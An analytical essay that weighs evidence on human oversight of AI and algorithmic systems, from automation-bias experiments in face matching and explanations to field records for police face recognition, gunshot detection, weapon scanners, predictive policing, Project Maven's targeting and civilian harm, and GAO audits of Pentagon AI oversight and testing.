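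People changed their answers more often after seeing a pair for 2 seconds than for 10. Hua and colleagues found no significant increase in how often people accepted the system's errors under time pressure, but the system made only two errors at each speed, too few to rule out an increase. Final accuracy was only slightly higher with more time, at 77.6 percent for 2 seconds and 79.8 percent for 10.

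A simple calculation shows why these reviewers added so little. Let s be the probability that the system is right and a the probability that the reviewer is right when they feel a certain level of confidence. If their mistakes are independent and they disagree, the odds that the reviewer is right are

a(1 − s) / [s(1 − a)]

The reviewer should overrule the system only if a is greater than s. In this experiment, first answers that participants marked "definitely" were right 73.9 percent of the time. By the formula, a participant who felt certain but disagreed with the system had a 19 percent chance of being right. An expert who was right 97 percent of the time when certain would have a 73 percent chance. Reviewers can therefore be useful even if they are less accurate than the system overall, but they need to recognise the cases in which they are more accurate.

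This comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a false match could lead to an arrest, a reviewer who rejects many correct matches to stop a few false ones may still be worth having. The reviewers in the experiment also had a difficult task, because the photographs disappeared before the verdict appeared, whereas a passport officer who disagrees with a machine can look at the traveller again.

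In most face-matching experiments, half the pairs show different people, but impostors are rare at a real border. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed 25 percent of mismatched pairs when half the pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50 percent when only a tenth were. Long runs of correct matches may train reviewers to miss the errors they most need to catch.

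Mueller and colleagues set the share of mismatches at 10 percent and used a real algorithm that got all 160 pairs right. They told participants that its accuracy in similar tests was above 99.9 percent. No participant got a perfect score, although anyone could have by always agreeing with the algorithm.

### Scores and explanations

In Mueller's experiments, 54 people saw the algorithm's similarity score, which indicates its confidence, and 56 saw only its verdict of match or mismatch. Overall accuracy was about the same in both groups. But those who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "same person", which makes it easier for an impostor to get through. They also became equally confident about clear and borderline cases, while people who saw the score were more cautious near the threshold. These results are a good reason to display scores at a border, but they don't show that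 scores help people catch the algorithm's errors, since the algorithm made none.

Confidence scores can also mislead the people checking a system's matches. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a picture of a robber alongside pictures of three candidates with confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. The scores were assigned at random, and all three candidates were lookalikes. Participants thought the man with the highest score looked most like the robber, but they were no more likely to pick him than the others. One of the three was picked by 110 participants, while 37 correctly answered that none was the robber.

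In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka replaced the scores with random biographical details. Participants most often picked the man who was described as having convictions for similar crimes. A detective who knows a candidate's record may see a resemblance partly because of the record, and then treat the resemblance and the record as separate pieces of evidence. Most participants did badly on a memory check at the end, so these results may be a poor guide to how an attentive examiner would behave.

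Stewart and Kukucka also describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the list of candidates from a fingerprint database before giving it to professional examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to declare it a match, even when it was the wrong one. Some examiners now want lists without scores or a meaningful order. Their preference is consistent with Mueller's result, because a score can show that the system's result for one pair is uncertain, while a ranking leads the examiner to expect a particular answer.

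Explanations have a worse record than scores. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Adding an explanation made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or its explanation contradicted itself. An intelligence analyst would probably benefit more from a link to the intercepted message than from the model's fluent explanation of why the message is important.

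In an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with a language model's help. When the model's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. The benefit depends on whether the model expresses doubt when its answers are likely to be wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues' tests suggest that agents often do this poorly on open-ended research tasks.

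Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people think before they see an AI's advice, including asking for a decision first and delaying the suggestion. Among 199 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. An agency that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer could easily pick the less safe one.

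### When people and systems do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

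Some people can improve on the results of a system that is better than the average person. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that a relatively skilled group of participants did better at face matching when using a simulated system than the group or the system did alone. Participants who trusted automation more also gained more from the advice. This is expected when the system is more accurate than the person, but the same trust would be harmful with a poor system. Mueller and colleagues, by contrast, found no relationship between people's scores on a questionnaire about trust in AI and how well they used the advice.

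Larger gains have come from having the person and the algorithm answer independently. UNSW (2018) describes an international study with 184 participants, including 87 trained facial examiners. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. Averaging works because people and algorithms make partly different mistakes. If the examiner sees the algorithm's verdict first, their mistakes become more alike and averaging helps less.

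Working with colleagues can help too. *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (2025) compared 61 examiners, 39 professional teams and six algorithms on 20 pairs of pictures in which one face wore a mask. The teams made the fewest errors, although the test was small.

Facial examiners are not typical of the people who check matches. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which passport officers did no better than untrained people, and another study in which German passport officers did better than novices but got worse with longer service. Officers do not reliably get better at face matching with experience, perhaps because they rarely find out when they have let an impostor through.

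### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Many laws and policies let governments use algorithms only if a person oversees the decisions. Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that this requirement can do harm. People are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the errors remain. The promise of oversight also makes a faulty system look acceptable and reduces outside scrutiny. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the overseer, who may have had no realistic chance of noticing the error.

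The face-matching experiments support Green's claim about ability, at least for untrained reviewers. They also show that the power to overrule a system is not enough, because every participant had that power and many used it when the system was right.

Judges have expertise and real authority, but their record of checking algorithms is mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk-assessment tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time. In one study, some judges outperformed the algorithm. In another, offenders' race, age and employment helped predict when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice, and Black offenders received longer sentences. Judges' discretion can therefore introduce their own bias as well as correct an algorithm's errors.

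Most of the evidence against Green comes from people with skill or information of their own. Trained examiners can add to an algorithm's accuracy, language-model users resist some wrong answers when they have sources, and West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public when they could check the aircraft's features. None of these experiments combined skill, ample time, independent information and authority to refuse, so they do not show how well review works when reviewers have all four. They also cannot test Green's claim that oversight policies make faulty systems look acceptable, because that claim is about institutions.

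Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and both would then need public approval. Evidence from volunteers would not be enough. The participants in these experiments risked only a wrong answer in an online survey, and the cadets received a tiny amount of course credit. Real consequences might make reviewers more careful, or they might make an officer afraid to overrule a machine in case it turns out to be right.

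Another difficulty is that AI systems can be wrong more often in experiments than in use. Half of the aircraft recommendations were wrong, as was one in 13 of the verdicts in Hua's experiment, compared with only about one in 32 alerts in the Western Australian police trial. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which Lyell and Coiera (2016) found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If so, experiments with frequent errors may overstate how alert reviewers would be after months with a system that is nearly always right.

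The aircraft and face-matching experiments also gave participants something to review every time. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert.

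## Field trials and performance records

Police and armed forces have used some of these systems for years, and there are records of how the systems performed. The organisation that runs a system has usually counted the results and defined success. Outside auditors who counted differently have sometimes reached very different conclusions.

### Live face recognition in London

Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials. In their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), they counted a match as correct only if an identity check confirmed it. Operators rejected 16 of the 42 alerts they could assess as not credible. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people but lost 4 in the crowd. Identity checks showed that 14 of the 22 people they stopped were the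 wrong person. The other 8, or 19 percent of the 42 alerts, were confirmed matches.

The police calculated an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 by dividing false alerts by the number of people who walked past. The Essex figures are also a rare field record of human review. Operators screened out 16 alerts, but at least 14 of the 26 they let through were wrong. Some people were on the watchlist for matters the courts had already dealt with, which is a fault in the records, not the model.

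The force moved from trials to regular use in 2020. At Oxford Circus that February, the cameras scanned about 8,600 faces and raised eight alerts, seven of them false.

The Metropolitan Police's results have since improved greatly. Its *Live Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2025) covers the year to September 2025, when the cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and raised 2,077 alerts. The force counted ten of these, or 0.5 percent, as false. Newer software, different thresholds and larger watchlists may all have contributed, but the totals don't show how much each one did.

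The cameras also led to 962 arrests over 203 deployments, or nearly five per deployment. More than a quarter of the arrests were for offences involving violence against women and girls. These are real benefits, and a force that scans millions of faces to find wanted people can fairly cite them. But the arrest count does not show how many of the same people officers would have found by going to their homes.

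Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people. The force said the imbalance was not statistically significant, but whether it was depends on who walked past the cameras. If half the passers-by were Black and everyone had the same risk of a false alert, eight or more out of ten would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. If the crowd matched London's population, which is about 13.5 percent Black, the chance would be about 4 in a million. The makeup of the watchlist matters too. The published totals don't include the crowd's ethnicity, and ten false alerts are too few to settle the question.

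### Gunshot detection

SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter, has claimed 97 percent accuracy for 2019 to 2021, with a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent. The consulting firm Edgeworth checked the calculation. The figures rely on police customers to report errors, so an alert counts as correct if nobody complains.

City auditors looked instead for evidence that someone had fired a gun. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police records showed evidence of a gun-related crime for 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent. The New York City Comptroller's 2024 audit reported that police confirmed a shooting after 8 to 20 percent of alerts in the months it sampled. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 to be unfounded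 and could not confirm the other 771.

These results are compatible with the company's. Officers may find nothing because someone fired into the air and drove away before they arrived, or because the noise was a firework, in which case they may not bother to report an error. The 771 unconfirmed alerts in New York could therefore include many real shots or hardly any. To find out, a city could compare alerts with video from the same streets. It could also fire guns at known times and places to measure how many shots the system misses.

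Eric Piza, a criminologist at Northeastern University, and his colleagues compared areas of Chicago and Kansas City that had gunshot detection with similar areas that did not. Police responded faster and collected more ballistic evidence where they had the system, but the researchers did not find fewer shootings. These results better support using the system to collect evidence than using it to prevent violence.

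### Weapon scanners

In 2024 New York tested scanners made by Evolv, an American company, at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The scanners use sensors and machine learning to distinguish weapons from phones and keys. The police counted 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. About 4 percent of scans produced a false alarm, but 118 of the 130 reported detections, or 91 percent, were false.

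The subway trial could not show how many weapons the scanners missed, because officers did not search everyone who passed through without an alarm. Officers found no guns, which could mean that nobody carried one or that the scanners missed them. In a small test with known weapons, which the BBC reported in 2022, Evolv's scanner missed large knives in 42 percent of 24 walk-throughs.

In a 2024 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission described a school where a student brought a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner and stabbed another student. Operators then raised the scanner's sensitivity, which produced false alarms about half the time. Guards who have to search so many bags may stop searching carefully and miss some of the additional weapons the scanner detects.

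### Predicting where crime will happen

Police use place-based prediction software to decide which small areas to patrol during a shift. PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, was among the best-known products. It analyzed past crimes using statistical methods similar to those for predicting earthquake aftershocks. These methods were not deep learning, but police had the same difficulty judging whether the software worked.

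*Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023), by the news organisation The Markup, analysed 23,631 predictions made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. It counted a prediction as successful if police received a report of the predicted type of crime in the predicted place and period. Fewer than 100 predictions, or less than half a percent, were successful.

Crime is rare in any one block on any one day, so even good predictions of where it will happen will usually be wrong. It is more useful to compare a model's predictions with the places police would otherwise have chosen. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), by George Mohler and colleagues, made that comparison in Los Angeles and Kent, England. The model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did. In Los Angeles, patrols guided by the model were associated with an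 average 7.4 percent drop in crime. Some of the researchers had founded or worked with the predictive policing company PredPol, so they had an interest in the result. But days were randomly assigned to the model or the analysts, which makes the comparison hard to dismiss.

Results were less encouraging in Shreveport, Louisiana, where a RAND evaluation of a different prediction model found no statistically significant reduction in property crime. Some districts didn't carry out the programme as planned, so it is difficult to tell whether the model was poor or was poorly used. In Plainfield, a police captain told The Markup that officers had rarely, if ever, used the predictions. The low success rate there is therefore evidence about the predictions, but almost no evidence of what patrols based on them would have achieved.

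### Project Maven's accuracy

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, sent its first object-detection models to Somalia in December 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book about the programme, reports that special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. With help from a contractor, they later found that the models could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one raid, a model detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, but more than half of its detections were wrong.

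A tool that is wrong so often can still help if missing a person would be serious and users can dismiss false detections quickly. It is much less useful to an analyst who has to check hundreds of detection boxes on a video.

Early models also did badly in new places. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Manson reports that the first generation's detection accuracy was below 30 percent, and sometimes below 10 percent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan managed only 30 percent in the Philippines. In Afghanistan people had walked across dusty yellow ground, while in the Philippines they walked in front of green jungle. This change in background is an example of covariate shift, and it cut the models'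 success rate by more than half even though people look much the same in both countries.

According to the best-known figures, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeated in 2026. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars gives the same figure for desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. It also reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys cause trouble.

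None of these accounts includes the number of images or how the testers treated false detections. A 60 percent "accuracy" could mean that Maven found 60 of every 100 real objects, which is the figure an officer needs when searching for tanks. It could instead mean that 60 of every 100 objects Maven marked were real, which is the figure an officer needs before firing at one.

Even if Maven found 60 percent of the real objects and analysts found 84 percent, those figures don't show whether analysts should use Maven. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.40 × 0.16 = 6.4 percent of objects and find nearly 94 percent. If Maven finds only objects that the analysts also find, together they still find just 84 percent. Maven could therefore help analysts considerably or not at all, but it would be a poor replacement for them in either case. The person in the bushes shows that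 Maven sometimes found things people had missed, but one example can't show how often.

These figures are old. Image models have improved since the tests, as their results on ImageNet-C and ObjectNet show, and the Pentagon may have retrained Maven's models many times. But Military Times was still citing the 2024 figures two years later, during a war in which Maven helped select targets, and no newer public comparison appears to exist.

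An experimental Air Force targeting model was also poorly calibrated. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson said it was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, while its own confidence estimate was 90 percent. He attributed this to training on the wrong data. According to Defense One, which reported his remarks, the model had first received images taken at an angle and then images from another sensor looking almost straight down.

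Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones for Ukraine, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives against targets in the open. No published count supports his estimate of fewer than half, but it is more credible because it goes against his commercial interest. Aero Center leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

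### Faster targeting

Maven has a better record for speed. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to pass possible targets to Ukraine. Kraus reports that the corps shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. The corps often included the location, elevation and time. These figures don't measure how many of the targets were real or how many Ukraine hit.

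An officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a report for Georgetown's CSET, Emelia Probasco found that about 20 people using Maven could handle roughly the work of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. If these comparisons are right, Maven saves a great deal of labour, and analysts could use some of the time saved to check targets more carefully.

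At the published speeds of 30 and 80 targets an hour, officers have two minutes or 45 seconds for each target, which suggests that they may not review them carefully. Kraus quotes an officer who described accepting the algorithm's recommendations in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This could be sensible if analysts had already checked the targets. Without a record of how often officers rejected a target, and how many rejections were correct, outsiders cannot tell whether the review was more than a formality.

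### Drones, boats and the source of the fault

Some of the recent public failures in autonomous weapons trials probably had little to do with a learned model, though people often attribute such failures to AI.

In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, spent four days in Alaska testing whether long-range attack drones could find and track a target and hit it with some accuracy while their navigation and communication signals were jammed. Two American companies, AV and Dragoon, took part. Military Times watched AV's drone fail repeatedly to find its target under jamming and then crash into a hill. Dragoon's drone flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire. Both had improved by the end, but neither did well under jamming. The published account does not give the number of runs or hits, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from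 it.

Trent Emeneker, who led the project, said it was too early to explain the results because jamming and software bugs interact in complicated ways. The drone's recordings might show the cause. If the target was in the camera's view and the learned vision model did not recognise it, the model caused the failure. If jamming sent the drone to the wrong valley, the target was never in view and a better vision model would not have helped.

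The project also had two Ukrainian companies under contract, each working with an American software firm. One had already met its testing requirements by flying its drones in Ukraine, so the Alaskan results do not cover every drone in the project, let alone all drones of this kind.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and that another had then hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. In an earlier incident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters' source blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software.

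The Wall Street Journal described another Navy test, in May 2025, in which more than a dozen drone boats failed, rejecting their commands and going idle as a safety measure. Sailors warned that people could have died. A boat that stops when it receives bad commands may be working as designed, but stopping in front of another vessel is dangerous.

| Record | What happened | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
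| Maven in the Philippines and in snow | Far fewer correct identifications than in familiar conditions | Learned model |
| Air Force targeting experiment | About 25% correct at 90% stated confidence | Learned model and its training data |
| Alaska drone trial | Missed targets and crashes under jamming | Not established: signals, software or learned model |
| Navy collision and capsizing | One boat stalled and was hit; another accelerated under tow | Software, links between systems and human error |
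| Navy test of May 2025 | Boats rejected commands and went idle | Software or communications |

The right fix depends on whether the model or another part of the system failed. More training images might help Maven in snow, but they would not help a boat whose two control programs cannot exchange messages. An overheated processor or a weak battery may also leave a drone drifting, which from a distance can look like a software failure. Investigators therefore need records of temperature, power, signals and commands as well as the model's output, because they could not determine the cause from video of the crash alone.

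### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The record for Somalia covers harm to civilians as well as accuracy. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, uses Airwars's counts to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The table uses the figures as Bot Mutiny relays them, and its last row is calculated from the others.

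| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

About 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths reflect the increase in strikes, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. At the earlier average number of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

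The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven of 64 strikes, or about 9, to one in five of 153, or about 31. By a standard test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed. The data therefore cannot establish that individual strikes became more dangerous to civilians, let alone that software was the cause.

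US policy also changed. In March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump approved the designation of part of Somalia as an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that a strike would harm no civilians. The administration loosened those rules and allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more extensively.

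The timing suggests that policy mattered a great deal. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) counted 34 strikes in the last nine months of 2017, more than in 2012 through 2016 combined, so the surge began before Maven arrived. The "before" period also includes about eight months under the looser rules, so not all of its strikes were carried out under the old ones.

None of this rules out Maven as a cause of civilian deaths. The programme was meant to find more targets and speed up strikes, so one would expect more strikes if it worked. It could have increased civilian deaths in this way without making any identification less accurate. Looser rules and faster software might also have reinforced each other, since an officer allowed to strike more often could make more use of extra targets.

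Separating these effects would require a list of the strikes that used AI, which the Pentagon rarely discloses. With that list, an analyst could compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules, though commanders may have used Maven for harder or more urgent cases, which would skew the comparison. The public record offers good support for Shabibi's narrower conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That lack of evidence does not show that Maven caused harm, although the headline's "Civilian Deaths Rose" could easily lead a reader to assume it did.

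A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The reply, as reported in Bot Mutiny, contains no figures. Palantir's platform came after the first models in Somalia, so the comparison is a poor guide to the system the US military uses now.

### Who counts civilian deaths

The counts are uncertain. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The record-keepers may therefore have been different in the last year of the comparison than in the first three, and more thorough recording alone could raise the count.

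The criteria may also differ. Airwars' dataset page estimated 91 to 167 civilian deaths in the campaign since 2007, counting declared or likely US actions. The newer analysis has a minimum of 104 (25 + 79) for only four years, which exceeds the low estimate for the whole campaign. It probably includes weaker allegations or later evidence. Identifying whose aircraft carried out a strike is also hard. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars may have attributed other forces' strikes to the United States in 2023. That year is outside the comparison, but the same problem could affect earlier years to a lesser degree.

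The military's own count was far lower. As of February 2020, US Africa Command had accepted only two civilian casualties from hundreds of air strikes and raids over more than a decade, according to The Intercept (2020). Its internal documents, however, listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians in the first half of 2019. The command may have had good reasons to reject some of those reports, but a record of two casualties is too small to show any effect of AI.

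The two acknowledged victims were a woman and a child, killed near El Buur in April 2018. The attackers had mistaken them for one adult man, according to an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center (2023). The attack came four months after Maven reached Somalia, but outsiders cannot tell whether the software played any part without the Pentagon's records.

### The Barisha strike

One strike is linked more specifically to Maven. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was going home from work at an olive press with two friends. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and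 Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat told NPR, the American public broadcaster, that he lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book, which is Shabibi's source for it. Bureau of AI's entry in a public register of AI incidents, *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, classifies the evidence as press reporting only.

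This detection would count as a success in an accuracy test, because there was a vehicle. A picture of a vehicle does not show whether the people inside are fighters or labourers, and nothing in the published account suggests that Maven tried to classify them. If Barakat's account is right, the fatal error was the later judgement that the vehicle was hostile. That error might not have happened without the detection, since nobody else had noticed the vehicle. A better detector could therefore lead to more mistaken attacks if its users don't become better at identifying who is inside the vehicles it finds.

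### Missing cases and missing comparisons

Nobody can tell from the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts how many wanted people the cameras missed. The force did measure misses in its early trials by adding people to the watchlist and sending them past the cameras, and it said in 2020 that the system would identify about 70 percent of wanted suspects. Misses are harder to measure in war, because vehicles that a drone overlooked may have moved before anyone returns to count them.

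Some uses do not appear in any public record. Kraus notes that Project Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years and that its budget is classified. In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school in Minab as a target. Military Times reported that the lawmakers were still waiting for an official explanation. It also cited a Politico report that the Pentagon had cut US Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. If the official count of civilian deaths falls after such a cut, the reason could be fewer deaths or fewer staff to investigate them.

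Field records also rarely include results for the method the system replaced. Police in London found hundreds of wanted people by scanning three million faces, but there is no published count of how many the same officers would have found without the cameras. The force could find out by turning the cameras off at randomly chosen deployments and comparing arrests, mistaken stops and hours worked. Mohler and colleagues' experiment in Los Angeles shows that police can run this kind of trial.

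Without that comparison, a benefit can also go unnoticed. In August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven was not involved. A member of the Maven team later claimed that the victims would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. He may be right, since a model might have spotted a child the crew overlooked, but it might also have correctly labelled the family's car as a car, which would not have prevented the strike. If the military still has the footage, it could run the models on it and on footage from strikes that hit their intended targets, then publish how often the models would have given useful warnings and how often false ones.

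## Audits, surveys and incident records

Auditors read contracts and test plans, interview staff and compare what they find with a rule or a promise. They seldom run a model on new data. Their reports are therefore good evidence of whether an agency can notice a failure, but weak evidence of how often its systems fail.

### Ten Pentagon AI projects

On 14 October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, released a study of the Pentagon's policy on "responsible AI". GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the policy to a 2021 memo that set out six tenets and a 2022 plan that listed 64 tasks for carrying them out. The tenets call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, says they are not binding rules.

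GAO surveyed officials from ten parts of the Pentagon, asking each about one AI project. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report carried by KJZZ.

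The six officials who had identified risks may well have the better-run projects, because a team that knows its detector misses vehicles in snow can warn the people who use it. The other four reported no identified risks, which could mean that their systems are safe or that nobody has checked them thoroughly.

The three "don't know" answers are more worrying, because drift appears only after a system is in use. Czyz pointed out that some were early-stage projects, so an official might reasonably not know yet. But monitoring depends on storing the system's inputs and outputs and later checking which outputs were right, which is much easier to plan before deployment than to add afterwards.

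The survey can't show how common these answers are across the Pentagon, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, because GAO did not choose the ten projects at random. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with anything from about 7 to 65 percent of all projects. The officials answered between June and August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), so their answers don't reflect the effects of the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which called for faster adoption of AI.

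GAO's findings about staff are firmer because they come from the Pentagon's own records. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 pieces of work were unfinished. A council for sharing problems and solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that time, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

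GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the division's staffing needs and give the council a charter that sets out its responsibilities and how often it meets. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

An older recommendation better shows whether the Pentagon follows through. In an earlier report, GAO found that the department had not assigned anyone to finish defining and identifying its AI workforce and had no timeline for doing so. GAO has now urged Congress to order the department to act on this. Until the department identifies that workforce, it cannot easily tell whether it has enough people who could evaluate a model.

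An agency can also satisfy an auditor without showing that its systems work. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, closed one recommendation to the AI office after the office documented that it had completed an implementation plan. The closure was proper because the Pentagon's own strategy required a plan, but the plan is not evidence about any model's accuracy.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

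Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee the testing of new weapons and report on their problems. Operational tests check whether a weapon works in the conditions troops will face. They are a good way to discover, for example, that a detector trained over desert fails over jungle.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Only 106 had been filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 the number had recovered to 45, according to the staffing table in GAO's June audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Cyber assessment posts fell from 10 to 5 and then rose to 9, while land warfare posts fell from 19 to 4 and rose only to 5.

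The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. GAO's table shows that 173 is the number left after the removals, although Breaking Defense gives it as the number before them. Before the cuts, the office had about two programmes for every authorised civilian post. With 173 programmes, it had almost six per post at the lowest staffing level, and would have nearly four with 45 posts. These ratios leave out military staff and contractors, and some of the posts are administrative.

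Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and others because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. The drop therefore doesn't mean that 92 weapons lost scrutiny they still needed. But programmes presumably also finished or merged in the previous four years, when the list never fell below 237.

Many newer weapons were never on the office's oversight list. The Pentagon can develop and buy weapons through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. By February 2026, the office oversaw just 15 of the roughly 110 efforts using that route, according to Military Times. Test officials told GAO they were concerned that the armed services could use it to avoid some legally required testing.

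The officials also said they had more programmes to assess, sometimes in fields they did not know well, and that weapons could reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Having just lost most of their colleagues may have biased them, but they also knew the work best. GAO did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a defect the office had missed. This is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers is also less likely to document such a defect.

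Hegseth's original order described the eliminated functions as redundant and not required by law, and estimated savings of $300 million a year. In November 2025 he made a broader argument: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops who wait years for a thoroughly tested drone may have to fight without one. A learned model can also perform worse after long testing, because the enemy may have changed its vehicles or camouflage since the developers collected their data.

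This is a reasonable argument for testing faster, or for giving troops an imperfect system with a clear account of its limits, but a weaker one for having fewer independent testers. Whether faster delivery reduces the danger to troops depends partly on how often the new weapons fail, which someone has to measure.

More staff alone would not have solved all of the Pentagon's testing problems. According to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), GAO found in December that the department's test policies did not fully match leading practices, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development. Repeated testing is especially important when a supplier keeps replacing its model.

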